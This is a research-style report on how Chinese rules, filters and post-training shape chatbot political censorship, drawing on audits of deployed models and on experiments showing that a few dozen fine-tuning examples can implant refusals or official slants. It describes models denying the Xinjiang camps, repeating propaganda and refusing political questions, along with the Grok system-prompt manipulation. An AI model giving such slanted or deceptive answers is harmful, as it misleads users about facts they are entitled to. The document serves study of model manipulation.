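Some of these numbers are not strict requirements. TC260 marks requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should", and failing to follow a recommendation does not affect the overall result. The sizes of the keyword list and the question banks are recommendations, while the pass marks are requirements. In the 2025 standard, only the 90% mark and the 5% limit on sources are in the main text, and the other figures are in an appendix "for reference". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated both documents, considers it unclear whether the state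 can enforce the stricter parts of the new standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

The data rules do not require companies to remove all material on forbidden subjects from training data. The data can pass the hand check with 4% illegal or unhealthy material, which could be about 40 billion tokens in a trillion-token collection. Companies may also use foreign text if they combine it "reasonably" with domestic text. TC260 previously prohibited training on information that Chinese law blocks, but the 2025 rules on data sources no longer contain this clause. A large collection that met the rules would very probably include accounts of 1989, so the company would have to control the model's output on the subject by other means.

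The state has tried to supply safer text. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that the Chinese authorities blocked Hugging Face, an American site where researchers share models and datasets, in 2023. Meanwhile, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training Chinese models. A July 2024 *Financial Times* article, quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, reported that Beijing had released a chatbot based on Xi Jinping's political philosophy and other official literature. Such a collection can teach a model the official view but is probably much too small to train a competitive general chatbot on its own.

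### What the rules require of training

Only one provision in TC260's 2024 document names training methods. It requires a company to improve its model through "targeted instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning" when monitoring of a running service reveals a safety problem. The 2025 standard repeats this but adds "and other methods". Neither document requires RLHF, DPO, GRPO or any other particular algorithm. Companies were already using both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to build chatbots in 2022.

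Other provisions leave companies more room to choose their methods, and show that the regulator mostly cares about the result. The 2025 standard makes the safety of a model's output one of the main measures of quality during training, and gives examples of ways to improve it, such as fine-tuning on data that people have labelled for safety. Under the 2024 document, a company could depart from the prescribed measures if it explained why and proved that its own had the same effect.

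One definition does push companies towards training. Both documents define model-generated content as the model's output before any further processing, and the 90% pass mark applies to this output. A company therefore cannot pass by filtering the output of a model that freely produces forbidden text. It has to change the model, or perhaps block questions before they reach it, which the definition does not clearly rule out.

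But a model could reach the required 90% while giving forbidden answers to half the questions on "socialist core values". A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on each of the eight risks in that category, or 400 in total. A model that failed 200 of these and answered everything else properly would score exactly 90%. The separate refusal test would probably catch such a model, because its pass mark is 95%.

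A crude censor would have more trouble with the questions that a model should answer. These must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, with at least 20 questions on each. A company could easily reach 95% on the refusal test by making its chatbot decline all political questions, but it would then fail the test on the questions it should answer. It needs a chatbot that discusses the Communist Party in acceptable terms and refuses only the questions that go too far. A keyword list is poor at telling the two kinds of question apart because both use the same words.

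China's rules therefore require some post-training in practice, but no techniques that were considered advanced when TC260 wrote the rules. A company can write acceptable answers to a few thousand political questions, train the model to reproduce them, and test it again. It must also label the data, and the 2025 standard requires at least one reviewer to approve every item of safety data. The people who do this work need to know the law and what the party currently wants, which they cannot learn from an alignment paper.

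### Filters in front of the model

Both documents also require companies to check what users type, using keywords, classifiers or other methods. Under the 2024 rules, a user who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day could lose access to the service. The 2025 standard lets each company set its own limit. It also extends keyword checks to the output of models that run on a user's own device, and the device must update its keyword list whenever it connects to the network.

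ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* suggests that approved models are probably subject to both value-alignment training and keyword filtering. Ablove and colleagues found that filters were common. In March 2025 they asked the chatbots of Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Alibaba 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They asked every question five times and recorded the traffic between the browser and the company's servers, so they could see whether a block came before the model began to answer or while it was answering.

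All five services blocked some questions immediately and cut off some answers partway through. Blocks on questions were very consistent, and on four of the services, any question blocked once was blocked in all five attempts. Blocks on answers were much less consistent because they depend on what the model happens to produce, and only 29 of the 349 questions that triggered one did so every time. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's servers had often sent most of an answer to the user's computer before blocking it, and the text sometimes appeared briefly on the screen.

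The models' own refusals were also inconsistent. Questions that were refused at least once were refused in three of five attempts on average. Asked five times in Chinese why Qin Gang had lost his post as foreign minister, Alibaba's Qwen called it a normal rotation of officials once and mentioned reports of an extramarital affair the other four times. Ablove and colleagues conclude that alignment alone is not yet reliable enough for companies that must obey strict censorship laws. However, they call these observations anecdotal, and the models are from early 2025, so training may have become more reliable since.

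Companies that know how to train a model still need filters. DeepSeek was skilled enough to invent GRPO, and the weights of its R1 model contain some political censorship, yet its chat service still relied on filters. Ablove and colleagues do describe alignment as an ideal tool for the Chinese government in principle, because users can see when an answer is blocked, while a slanted answer looks like any other.

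### What companies told reporters

The *Wall Street Journal*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported in July 2024 that companies must prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether their models give safe answers, and must also submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the models will decline. About half of the questions to be declined concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) quotes both figures.

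These numbers are 10 to 35 times the written minimum for test questions and 10 to 20 times the minimum for refusals. Monthly updates make a question bank grow, but uncertainty is probably a bigger reason. A company that does not know what officials will ask has good reason to prepare for far more than 2,000 questions. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that a special team from the CAC had carried out the audit in a conference room at the company's office. Over a process that took months, the company failed without learning exactly why, asked others in the industry for advice, and passed on the second attempt after "a bit of guessing and adjusting".

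Companies may also use the questions for training, as the 2025 standard suggests, which takes more examples than testing. Even 10,000 refusals would not be many by the industry's standards, since DeepSeek trained its safety reward model on 106,000 prompts. The CAC may also have demanded more in private than TC260 had written down, or the sources may have described a few large companies. The published accounts do not show which of these explanations are right.

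Later reporting is closer to the written rules. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report about a "cottage industry" of agencies that prepare chatbots for a test of 2,000 questions, with a refusal rate of at least 95% on politically sensitive prompts. Under the standard, these are two separate tests. The company must build its own bank of at least 2,000 questions, and the 95% applies to a smaller bank of questions that the chatbot should refuse. The agencies matter more than the exact numbers, because a company that can buy their experience has less need to work everything out from research papers. Such consultants were already working in 2024, when some spoke to the *Financial Times*.

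They told the newspaper about the limit on refusals, which it described as 5% of the questions put to a model. The written limit covers only questions that the model should answer, but companies still had to find acceptable replies to many political questions. Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*, which retells the same article, cites the questions of whether China has human rights and whether Xi is a great leader. A developer in Shanghai said that models have to answer during the tests, but that nobody pays attention once they are in public use, so some companies then block all questions about Xi. Semafor's *China intensifies AI censorship* (2024) also reports that some chatbots reject most questions that mention him. If this is typical, companies need to train their models fairly well to pass the test but can use crude blocking afterwards.

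### A leaked dataset and other governments

Censors can also use a language model to examine other people's writing. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a leaked 300-gigabyte dataset containing 133,000 pieces of content and prompts that tell a model how to classify and rank sensitive material. Its 38 categories range from sport and culture to politically controversial subjects. The dataset's origin is unknown. Some analysts see it as a sign that AI is replacing a system that needed thousands of human censors.

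The dataset seems to be meant for monitoring public opinion, so it is not direct evidence of how companies censor chatbots. But it does suggest that a censor can get a model to classify text usefully by describing the categories in a prompt. Like using a system prompt, this requires no new alignment method, only a model that already follows instructions well. A censor could classify chatbot answers the same way.

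Much less is known about other authoritarian states. For Russia, Iran and Vietnam, Ball and Hackemann rely on a single 2025 report by Vesteinsson and colleagues, and do not say which methods those governments use or how well the methods work. China's experience may be a poor guide to what other states need, because few of them have companies as capable as Alibaba or DeepSeek. But they can copy the Chinese standard, which specifies how large a keyword list should be and how to test the result.

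### An invented example: a filter and a tuned model

These invented figures illustrate what a better technique might add. Suppose a chatbot receives one million queries, of which 10,000 (1%) are political questions that the government wants blocked. A keyword filter catches 80% of these and wrongly blocks 2% of the other 990,000. A model with good post-training catches 95% and wrongly blocks 0.5%.

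| | Keyword filter | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Political queries caught | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Political queries missed | 2,000 | 500 |
| Other queries wrongly blocked | 19,800 | 4,950 |
| Share of blocked queries that were political | 29% | 66% |

The filter already does most of the censoring. The tuned model catches 1,500 more political queries, but its larger advantage is that it wrongly blocks 14,850 fewer ordinary ones. Ordinary queries are so much more common than political ones that, even with a small error rate, most of the people the filter blocks have asked nothing forbidden.

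Engineers could add keywords to the filter until it also caught 95% of political queries, but it might then wrongly block 6% of other queries, or 59,400. They could instead put the original filter in front of the tuned model. If the two made their mistakes independently, only 100 political queries would get past both, but together they would wrongly block about 24,650 other queries. The two would probably miss some of the same political queries, such as those in unusual slang, so more than 100 would get through.

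The filter's 80% refusal rate would fall short of the 95% that China's standard requires, while the tuned model would just reach it. Both wrongly refuse well under 5% of ordinary requests, but the standard measures wrongful refusals on questions about subjects like China's political system and history, where a filter would do much worse. A company with only a filter would therefore have trouble passing both tests.

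The table also leaves out the quality of the answers. Better alignment methods could make slanted answers, which a filter cannot write, more fluent and consistent. Qwen, for instance, could then give the official explanation for Qin Gang's removal five times out of five.

How much this matters depends on what the government wants. A government that only wants silence on a known list of subjects can mostly get it with a filter, and may not care how many harmless questions the filter blocks. The Chinese government apparently does care, since it limits wrongful refusals and wants Chinese companies to do well at home and abroad. Woo (2025), in *China is worried AI threatens party rule*, describes it as enforcing tough rules while hoping that the country's models stay competitive. Axios reports that political controls take up development time and computing power that companies could otherwise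 use to improve their models. Techniques that make these controls more precise and reduce the time and computing power they need would ease the conflict between control and competitiveness.

Better techniques would also help a government that wants to persuade people, because users may be less likely to look elsewhere after a smooth answer than after a refusal. Neither system in the example would satisfy a government that tolerated no mistakes. At 100 million queries a day, the tuned model would still let through 50,000 political ones, and users could share screenshots of the worst answers. The government would also need other controls, such as filters, human monitors and the threat of closing the company.

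The Chinese government does not accept a filter alone, so published training methods save Chinese companies some work. But fairly simple fine-tuning is probably enough to meet the written rules, so more advanced methods matter less for getting a chatbot approved than for making a censored chatbot pleasant to use and its slanted answers hard to recognise.

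## What audits of deployed chatbots show

Audits test how far companies have achieved what Chinese rules require. Outsiders put the same political questions to many chatbots and score the answers without the developers' help.

### Pan and Xu's 145 questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) questioned nine models about Chinese politics. Four came from Chinese developers: BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and a DeepSeek model from 2025. The others were three of OpenAI's GPT models and two versions of Meta's Llama 2.

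They took their 145 questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked one by one. Nearly all the questions have the form "Please tell me about", followed by a person, event, law or organisation. Most models received every question in 100 separate conversations, which makes 14,500 answers for each model in one language. The results for questions in Chinese were:

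| | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | about 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | about 18% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | about 8% |
| American models | 0–3% | 6–10% (GPT models only) |

The refusal rates are the strongest result. Pan and Xu classified short answers containing phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot" as refusals, and this method agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time.

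Their measure of accuracy is less reliable. It counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, so an answer about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested. The measure matched human judgement 83% of the time. By this measure, two of the four Chinese models did no worse than the American ones. Some inaccurate answers look like censorship. One Chinese model disputed that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist, and another described internet censorship as managing the internet "in accordance with the law" without mentioning the Great Firewall. But a third called the Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. That answer would not serve a censor's purposes, and a model might produce it if its training data contained almost nothing about Liu.

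Pan and Xu also report that, even excluding refusals, Chinese models gave shorter answers. This is weak evidence, because their supplement shows that much of the difference comes from GPT-4o, which averaged nearly 1,000 characters per answer. ChatGLM's answers were longer than GPT-4's.

### Why the English answers matter

Chinese models might refuse simply because of their training data. Censors have removed a lot from the Chinese internet, and a model trained on what remains would learn little about protests and dissidents. If this were the whole explanation, the models should do much better in English, because people beyond the reach of Chinese censors have written plenty of English text about Tiananmen.

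Pan and Xu therefore asked the questions in English too, except to Ernie Bot. The models refused more often in Chinese, as the explanation predicts, but the difference between the two languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. A model trained on ordinary English text should discuss Tiananmen in English unless someone changes how it handles politics, so a refusal in English is probably the result of such a change.

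This inference has some gaps. Models carry knowledge from one language to another, so a model trained mostly on Chinese text could be missing the same facts when it answers in English. A developer could also filter the English training text or block questions on its servers. Both would be deliberate, but neither requires aligning the model.

Another comparison makes it unlikely that the Chinese models' refusals were due only to technical weakness. Pan and Xu marked 30 of the questions as less sensitive, including those about Xi Jinping, China's charity law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these far less often, and the gap with the American models was smaller. A model that was simply weak or quick to refuse would have refused these questions too. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues such as the treatment of Uyghurs and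 Tibetans. It hardly ever refused questions about leaders and government policies, for which an official answer exists.

ChatGLM's low refusal rate also fits the view that regulation matters, because the version tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect. But it is only one model, and its academic origins may explain the difference. Pan and Xu say their study does not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

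Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, compared four models on 60 issues about the United States and China and found that, overall, the language of the question affected political bias more than the model's country of origin did. This need not contradict Pan and Xu, whose clearest result is about refusals. A company can easily make a chatbot refuse in every language, while the slant of its other answers may depend more on what people have written in each language.

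Both effects appear in a test of GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that the French company Mistral also offers to its customers. In the French newsletter *Europe, we have a problem*, Mendès France (2026) counted propaganda or refusals in 64% of GLM's answers in Chinese and 47% of its answers in English.

### Company benchmarks from 2026

Several companies, most with a commercial interest in the results, have since tested newer models. On 28 September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 hand-picked questions. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report, gives the main results. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers to between 17% and 41% of the questions. Otherwise they repeated the official Chinese position, evaded the question or refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro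 refused to answer about two-thirds of the questions.

Two Western models, Mistral Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, gave balanced answers 92% and 70% of the time, respectively. Anthropic does not take orders from Beijing, so a score well below 100% does not in itself indicate state censorship. But the best Chinese model still scored 29 points lower than Sonnet.

Aleph Alpha also found official Chinese views in answers to questions that were not about China. When asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's approach to governing the internet.

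Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign AI" to governments and businesses, so it may gain customers who decide against Qwen. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports that Cohere, the Canadian company that has agreed to buy Aleph Alpha, serves the same market. Jarvis AI points out this commercial interest but also notes that Aleph Alpha published its method and sample answers, so others can check them.

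LatticeFlow AI, a Swiss company that sells tools for controlling AI risks, claims that political bias grows as Chinese models become more capable. In its press release, *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates*, the company says that Qwen 3.7 Max was closer to the "Chinese pole" than the smaller Qwen3 32B in all six categories of Chinese politics. But the comparison cannot show that capability caused the difference, because the models belong to different generations and Alibaba may have changed its training data or its instructions between them.

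Most benchmarks need a person or another model to decide what a neutral answer is. LatticeFlow avoids this by splitting answers into individual claims and measuring where Chinese and Western models agree. But the neutral point then depends on which models the company chooses, and adding more Chinese models could move it.

The American laboratory Nous Research had a more direct interest in its results. According to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba's AI to say things China usually censors*, Nous found propaganda in 22% of the answers from Qwen3.8-27B and announced this along with its own retrained version of the model. Pan and Xu have smaller interests. Pan owns shares in Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and Xu owns shares in Microsoft. They disclose these holdings and say the holdings did not influence the study.

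### Chinese models that criticise the government

The most varied results come from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. It benefits from demand for such tests, but less obviously from any particular result. For *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), the company asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of open-ended questions in five language versions, including Simplified and Traditional Chinese. It scored answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China).

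Some Chinese models openly criticised the government. When Vals AI asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered yes and added that the United Nations, journalists and academic researchers had documented the violations extensively. DeepSeek's latest model often refused political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused and were more likely to answer and endorse the official position.

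An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official positions or describes the government favourably from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, so accurate praise can raise a model's score. The published chart also lets readers count refusals as 0, count them as +1 or leave them out, and that choice could greatly change the score of a model that refuses as often as DeepSeek's.

When Vals AI required yes-or-no answers, the results sometimes changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about which answer the test expected. Chinese models typically refused less and endorsed fewer official positions when they ran inside software for coding agents. A single percentage for how censored a model is can therefore mislead, even if the auditors counted correctly.

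### Different behaviour under the same rules

These companies all operate under the same Chinese rules, yet one model refuses most sensitive questions, another answers with the party line, and a third sometimes criticises the government. If compliance required one difficult technique, the approved models would probably behave more alike. There are also many approved models. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, an overview from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), reports that 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered with the regulator by November 2025.

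The differences do not seem to depend on developers' technical skill either. DeepSeek is among China's most capable developers, but its models refuse more often than most of their current rivals. It may prefer blunt refusals because they are safer for the company. This pattern is consistent with the written rules, which require little technical skill to follow, and suggests that how a chatbot complies depends partly on how cautious its developer is.

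A chatbot may answer frankly in an audit even if the regulator would not tolerate the answer. China's rules cover services offered to the public in China, and a company may add filters there that foreign users never encounter. Officials are also likely to test in Chinese. Vals AI found that Chinese models gave more pro-China answers in Chinese than in English, so a model could satisfy the regulator and still criticise the government in English.

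Some of the frank answers may be failures of censorship, which an audit can't distinguish from answers the company allowed. A company might want its model to defend the government in every answer but be unable to control it that precisely. Better alignment methods would then help the company censor more thoroughly, and publishing them could do harm even though complying with censorship rules is fairly easy.

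### Censorship absorbed from training text

Western models sometimes censor their answers even though no government has told their developers to make them do so. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 study by Ahmed and Knockel that found this with questions in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. Hong Kong and Taiwan mostly use Traditional Chinese, so comparing the scripts helps to separate the influence of mainland text from that of the language. Ozerov reports that answers were slightly but consistently more pro-China in the simplified script.

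The probable cause is that the models' Chinese training data includes state media. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* examines CulturaX, a public collection of web text with 189.5 million Chinese documents. About 1.64% of them, or roughly 3.1 million, closely resemble state-coordinated media. The share is far higher among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the subjects that matter most to the state.

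In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Waight and colleagues tested whether state media in training data affects chatbots' answers. As Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune*, GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Because this difference could have other causes, such as a politer style of writing about officials, the team also trained an existing model further on state media. Its answers about China's government became more favourable. In an audit of 37 countries, they found that models tended to answer more favourably about a country with little press freedom in its language.

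Mendès France asked Mistral Medium about the camps in Xinjiang, where China has detained Uyghurs. The model denied that the camps existed in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese but in none of the answers in French or English, though there were only ten of those. Mistral Large 4 refused in Chinese to write a tribute to the victims of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, sometimes citing Chinese law. Chinese censors had no obvious say in how Mistral trained these models, so the training text is the most likely cause, but the test cannot confirm this.

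Text from other chatbots may have the same effect. Jarvis AI reports that Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2 followed the party line in 17% of its answers in Aleph Alpha's benchmark. Aleph Alpha attributes this to about 3,500 training records that Nvidia had produced with DeepSeek and Qwen models, out of 9.3 million. If that is correct, less than 0.04% of the data had a remarkably strong effect, but Jarvis AI cautions that the explanation is an interpretation and not a proven mechanism.

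These cases also slightly weaken Pan and Xu's inference, because a model might have learned to refuse from another chatbot's answers without its developer intending it. This explanation is less plausible for the Chinese models from 2023, when there was much less chatbot output to learn from.

A state that fills the web with its own text can therefore influence foreign models without using any alignment method. Withholding alignment research would not prevent this and could make it harder to correct. A company that finds that its chatbot denies the camps exist when answering in Chinese will probably want to fix this with further training, using the same methods a censor would use to introduce the denial.

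### Grok and the system prompt

xAI's chatbot Grok is the best-known case of a model whose politics apparently changed with its instructions. Ball and Hackemann recount that Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers that he disliked, on subjects such as left-wing violence and non-binary genders.

In May 2025, Grok brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. In July, Grok posted antisemitic replies, some of which praised Hitler, after the "politically incorrect" instruction was added. xAI apologised and said that the faulty instructions had been active for 16 hours and that the underlying language model was not at fault.

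If xAI's account is right, a few lines of text changed Grok's behavior in both episodes without any retraining, but they worked badly. In May, Grok raised the subject so often that users quickly noticed the manipulation. In July, an instruction to be less cautious about one kind of claim also led Grok to make other kinds that xAI presumably did not want. A government that cares about its reputation would find either result embarrassing. However, outsiders can't verify much of xAI's account, and Ball and Hackemann describe Grok as "realigned", which could also include training.

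System prompts can also slant a model's answers without asking for any political position. Ozerov describes a test in which Vals AI told models only which country they were working in. Some gave answers more favourable to China when the prompt placed them at a company in mainland China than at one in the United States. A censor who wanted only a mild slant might get it this way with almost no effort, but would have little control over which answers changed.

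### Tracing an answer to a method

Outsiders can narrow down where a restriction comes from by running the weights themselves, as Naseh and colleagues did with R1, or by asking in several languages. They would expect roughly this:

| Source of the restriction | When an outsider runs the weights alone | When the language changes |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the company's servers | disappears | depends on the filter |
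| System prompt | disappears | usually remains |
| Post-training | remains | usually remains, perhaps weaker |
| Training text | remains | weaker outside the censored language |

Pan and Xu sent most of their questions through programming interfaces, so they could not always tell a model's refusal from a block that the company had added. They also noticed controls that their figures leave out. Ernie Bot sometimes suggested a change of subject and then deleted the conversation.

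Even when the restriction is clearly in the weights, auditors cannot tell from the answers which method put it there. Fine-tuning on written examples, RLHF, DPO and GRPO could all produce the same refusal. A slanted answer about Taiwan would also look the same whether the engineers took their method from an American paper or devised it themselves.

In 2023, BaiChuan refused 60% of Pan and Xu's questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32%. DeepSeek didn't publish GRPO until 2024, so neither company needed that paper to make its model refuse so often. RLHF was already public, and the audits cannot show whether Baidu would have reached that refusal rate without it.

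Newer Chinese models apparently rely less on refusals and more on slanted answers. Ozerov and LatticeFlow AI both describe this pattern, though DeepSeek was the main exception in Ozerov's tests. Improvements in published methods may explain the shift, but so may stronger base models, more experienced consultants or a change in what officials want. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train the same model with different methods and compare how well each version censors.

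## Experiments that put political censorship into a model

In an experiment, unlike an audit, researchers choose the starting model, the training data and the method, so they can measure what it takes to make a model censor. Few groups have tried this with Chinese political censorship. Naseh and colleagues did it most directly, after studying what DeepSeek's R1 censors.

### What R1 censors

To find sensitive subjects, the researchers searched an archive run by the news organisation China Digital Times and collected 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet. They used these to draw up 96 topics. About 90% of the 10,030 prompts in their final collection came from posts on Reddit and Twitter, and GPT-4o wrote the rest.

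The researchers kept only prompts that R1 censored, so the collection can't show how often R1 censors. To measure the rate, they had another model write 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign, was among the topics R1 censored least, but it still censored 67% of those questions.

The behaviour did not carry over equally to other languages and tasks. When the team translated the 10,030 English prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. They saw no censorship when they asked it to summarise or translate articles about sensitive subjects. R1 seems to have learned to censor answers to direct questions, so anyone who has a forbidden article could still paste it in and get a summary or translation.

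DeepSeek-V3, the company's general model, which contributed to R1's training, censored only 13% of the same prompts. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030, although Alibaba's web chatbot was much stricter with the same model. The prompts were chosen because R1 censored them, so any other model would look lenient, but these gaps are very large. Most of R1's censorship therefore probably came from its own later training.

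### Thirty examples about Taiwan

Naseh and colleagues then tried to transfer the censorship to another model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They took a public set of 1,000 examples for teaching a model to reason and added up to 30 prompts about Taiwan with R1's censored answers. They used this data to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chatbot from Alibaba, with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on four Nvidia A100 chips. They kept another 200 Taiwan prompts for testing.

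With 10 examples, the new model censored 82% of the test prompts, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. Choosing the 10 to cover different aspects of the subject raised the rate only to 84.5%. Replacing R1's official answers with one stock refusal raised it to 98.5%, probably because a fixed sentence is easier to learn. Refusals therefore take fewer examples to teach than slanted answers, but here the difference was only about 20 examples.

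If each of the 96 topics needed 30 examples, and training on one topic had no effect on the others, a censor would need 2,880 examples, fewer than the 5,000 to 10,000 questions to be refused that Chinese companies reportedly already have to submit. The real number may be lower, because the model also began to censor ten other sensitive topics without receiving any examples of them. Naseh and colleagues treat this spillover as unintended, but a censor with a long list of forbidden subjects would welcome most of it.

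A censor would find this less welcome if the model also began to refuse harmless questions. None of the test sets consisted of questions about Taiwan that a censor would want answered, so the experiment provides little evidence of how precisely the refusals were targeted. China's 5% limit on wrongful refusals may not catch this problem either. CEIAS points out that companies most likely write the harmless test questions themselves, so a model could pass and still refuse harmless questions close to a sensitive subject.

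The training had another side effect. On questions about biology, chemistry and physics, the model more often skipped its written reasoning, as R1 does when it censors, though it still gave an answer. Its scores on standard tests changed little:

| Taiwan examples added | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | MATH 500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 41.9% | 84.6% |
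| 1 | 10.0% | 41.9% | 81.0% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 44.9% | 81.0% |
| 30 | 20.0% | 43.4% | 81.2% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so those differences amount to two or three correct answers at most. On MATH 500, every version with Taiwan examples scored lower than the version without them. But the scores were as low with one example as with thirty, which suggests ordinary variation between training runs rather than an effect of censorship.

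The experiment covered one topic and one small model from a Chinese company. The model may already have tended to give the official answer on Taiwan, in which case the examples only strengthened an existing habit. The team also got its censored answers ready-made from R1. Another government could copy Chinese censorship of Taiwan just as easily, but R1 has no stock answers about that government's own president or its own massacres.

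A person or a chatbot would have to write the training answers. According to *Deception Detection in Chinese LLMs*, a project write-up, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Chinese developers had used its Claude model to produce censorship-safe answers to political questions for training their own models. If so, a commercial product supplied training data that no alignment paper contains.

### Distillation that left the censorship behind

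DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. Naseh and colleagues ran their 10,030 prompts on all six and found censorship in 0.15% to 0.30% of the answers.

CTGT, a small AI company in San Francisco, got a similar result with a newer model. Semafor reported in July 2026 that the company had trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and asked both models about the detention of Uyghurs. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of the camps, while the new model answered that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

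CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla (username cgorlla), describes the test in a Hacker News post, *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. The company trained OpenAI's open-weights model GPT-OSS-120B on financial problems, then tested it with 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair matched a Chinese subject with a foreign one, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. A model that avoids discussing atrocities in general would do badly on both prompts, while one that censors for China would do badly only on the Chinese one.

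Four language models scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores agreed closely with 96 human scores. On the main political pairs, DeepSeek's model had a 45-point gap between Chinese and foreign subjects. Every distilled model's gap stayed within one point of that of the model it started from.

This doesn't contradict the Taiwan experiment, because Naseh and colleagues deliberately included censored answers in their training data, while CTGT's data had no material on subjects sensitive in China. Several people who replied to Gorlla's post thought this made the result obvious.

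Gorlla answered that companies mostly distil models for narrow tasks like this one, and that some of them fear the new model will inherit hidden traits from its teacher. Research on "subliminal learning" gives that fear some basis. In it, a model picked up its teacher's liking for owls from training data made up only of numbers. But this worked when the two models came from the same family, and DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models come from different families.

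CTGT plans to repeat the test with a Chinese starting model such as Qwen. That would be useful, but being Chinese doesn't mean Qwen shares DeepSeek's original weights. Distilling one DeepSeek model into another that started from the same weights would be a harder test. CTGT's method also trained the model only on the 100 or so tokens that followed each mistake in its reasoning, so DeepSeek could have only a small influence on it.

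DeepSeek's own distilled models fit the same explanation. Most of their few refusals concerned the Tiananmen massacre, and Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that some censored answers had accidentally been included in the 800,000 examples.

CTGT has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells customised models to financial companies and other regulated businesses. Gorlla told Semafor that these customers are hesitant about anything with a Chinese origin. CTGT says the models it sells do not use Chinese ones, but it would have more to offer if customers stopped worrying about Chinese origin. It has published its prompts and code, so others can repeat the test. Semafor notes that CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over.

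A developer who distils a Chinese model for ordinary work will therefore probably not copy its censorship by accident. Copying it deliberately requires asking the model political questions and training on its answers, which takes little effort.

### How few examples change a model's politics

Experiments on American politics also needed very little data. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 questions on subjects such as immigration, race and science. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on one side's answers about one subject.

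Training on a thousand examples moved both models strongly in the intended direction, and a hundred were enough for a clear shift. The effect persisted when political examples made up only 2% of the training data. It also spread between subjects. For example, GPT-3.5 moved far to the right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. The larger models were easier to move than the smaller ones, which is evidence against the hope that better models will resist manipulation.

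Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used even blander material. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, factually defensible answers to economics questions, slanted either right or left. The model's answers then shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even food. Fifty answers to workplace questions, in the style of a diversity consultant, moved the model almost as far left as the 200 left-wing economics answers did.

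These shifts were often larger than a sensible censor would want. When the researchers posed open questions, such as one asking for an opinion of Black people, the version trained on right-wing economics gave extreme answers 28% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. A government that trained its chatbot to praise its economic policy could also make it give extreme answers about race.

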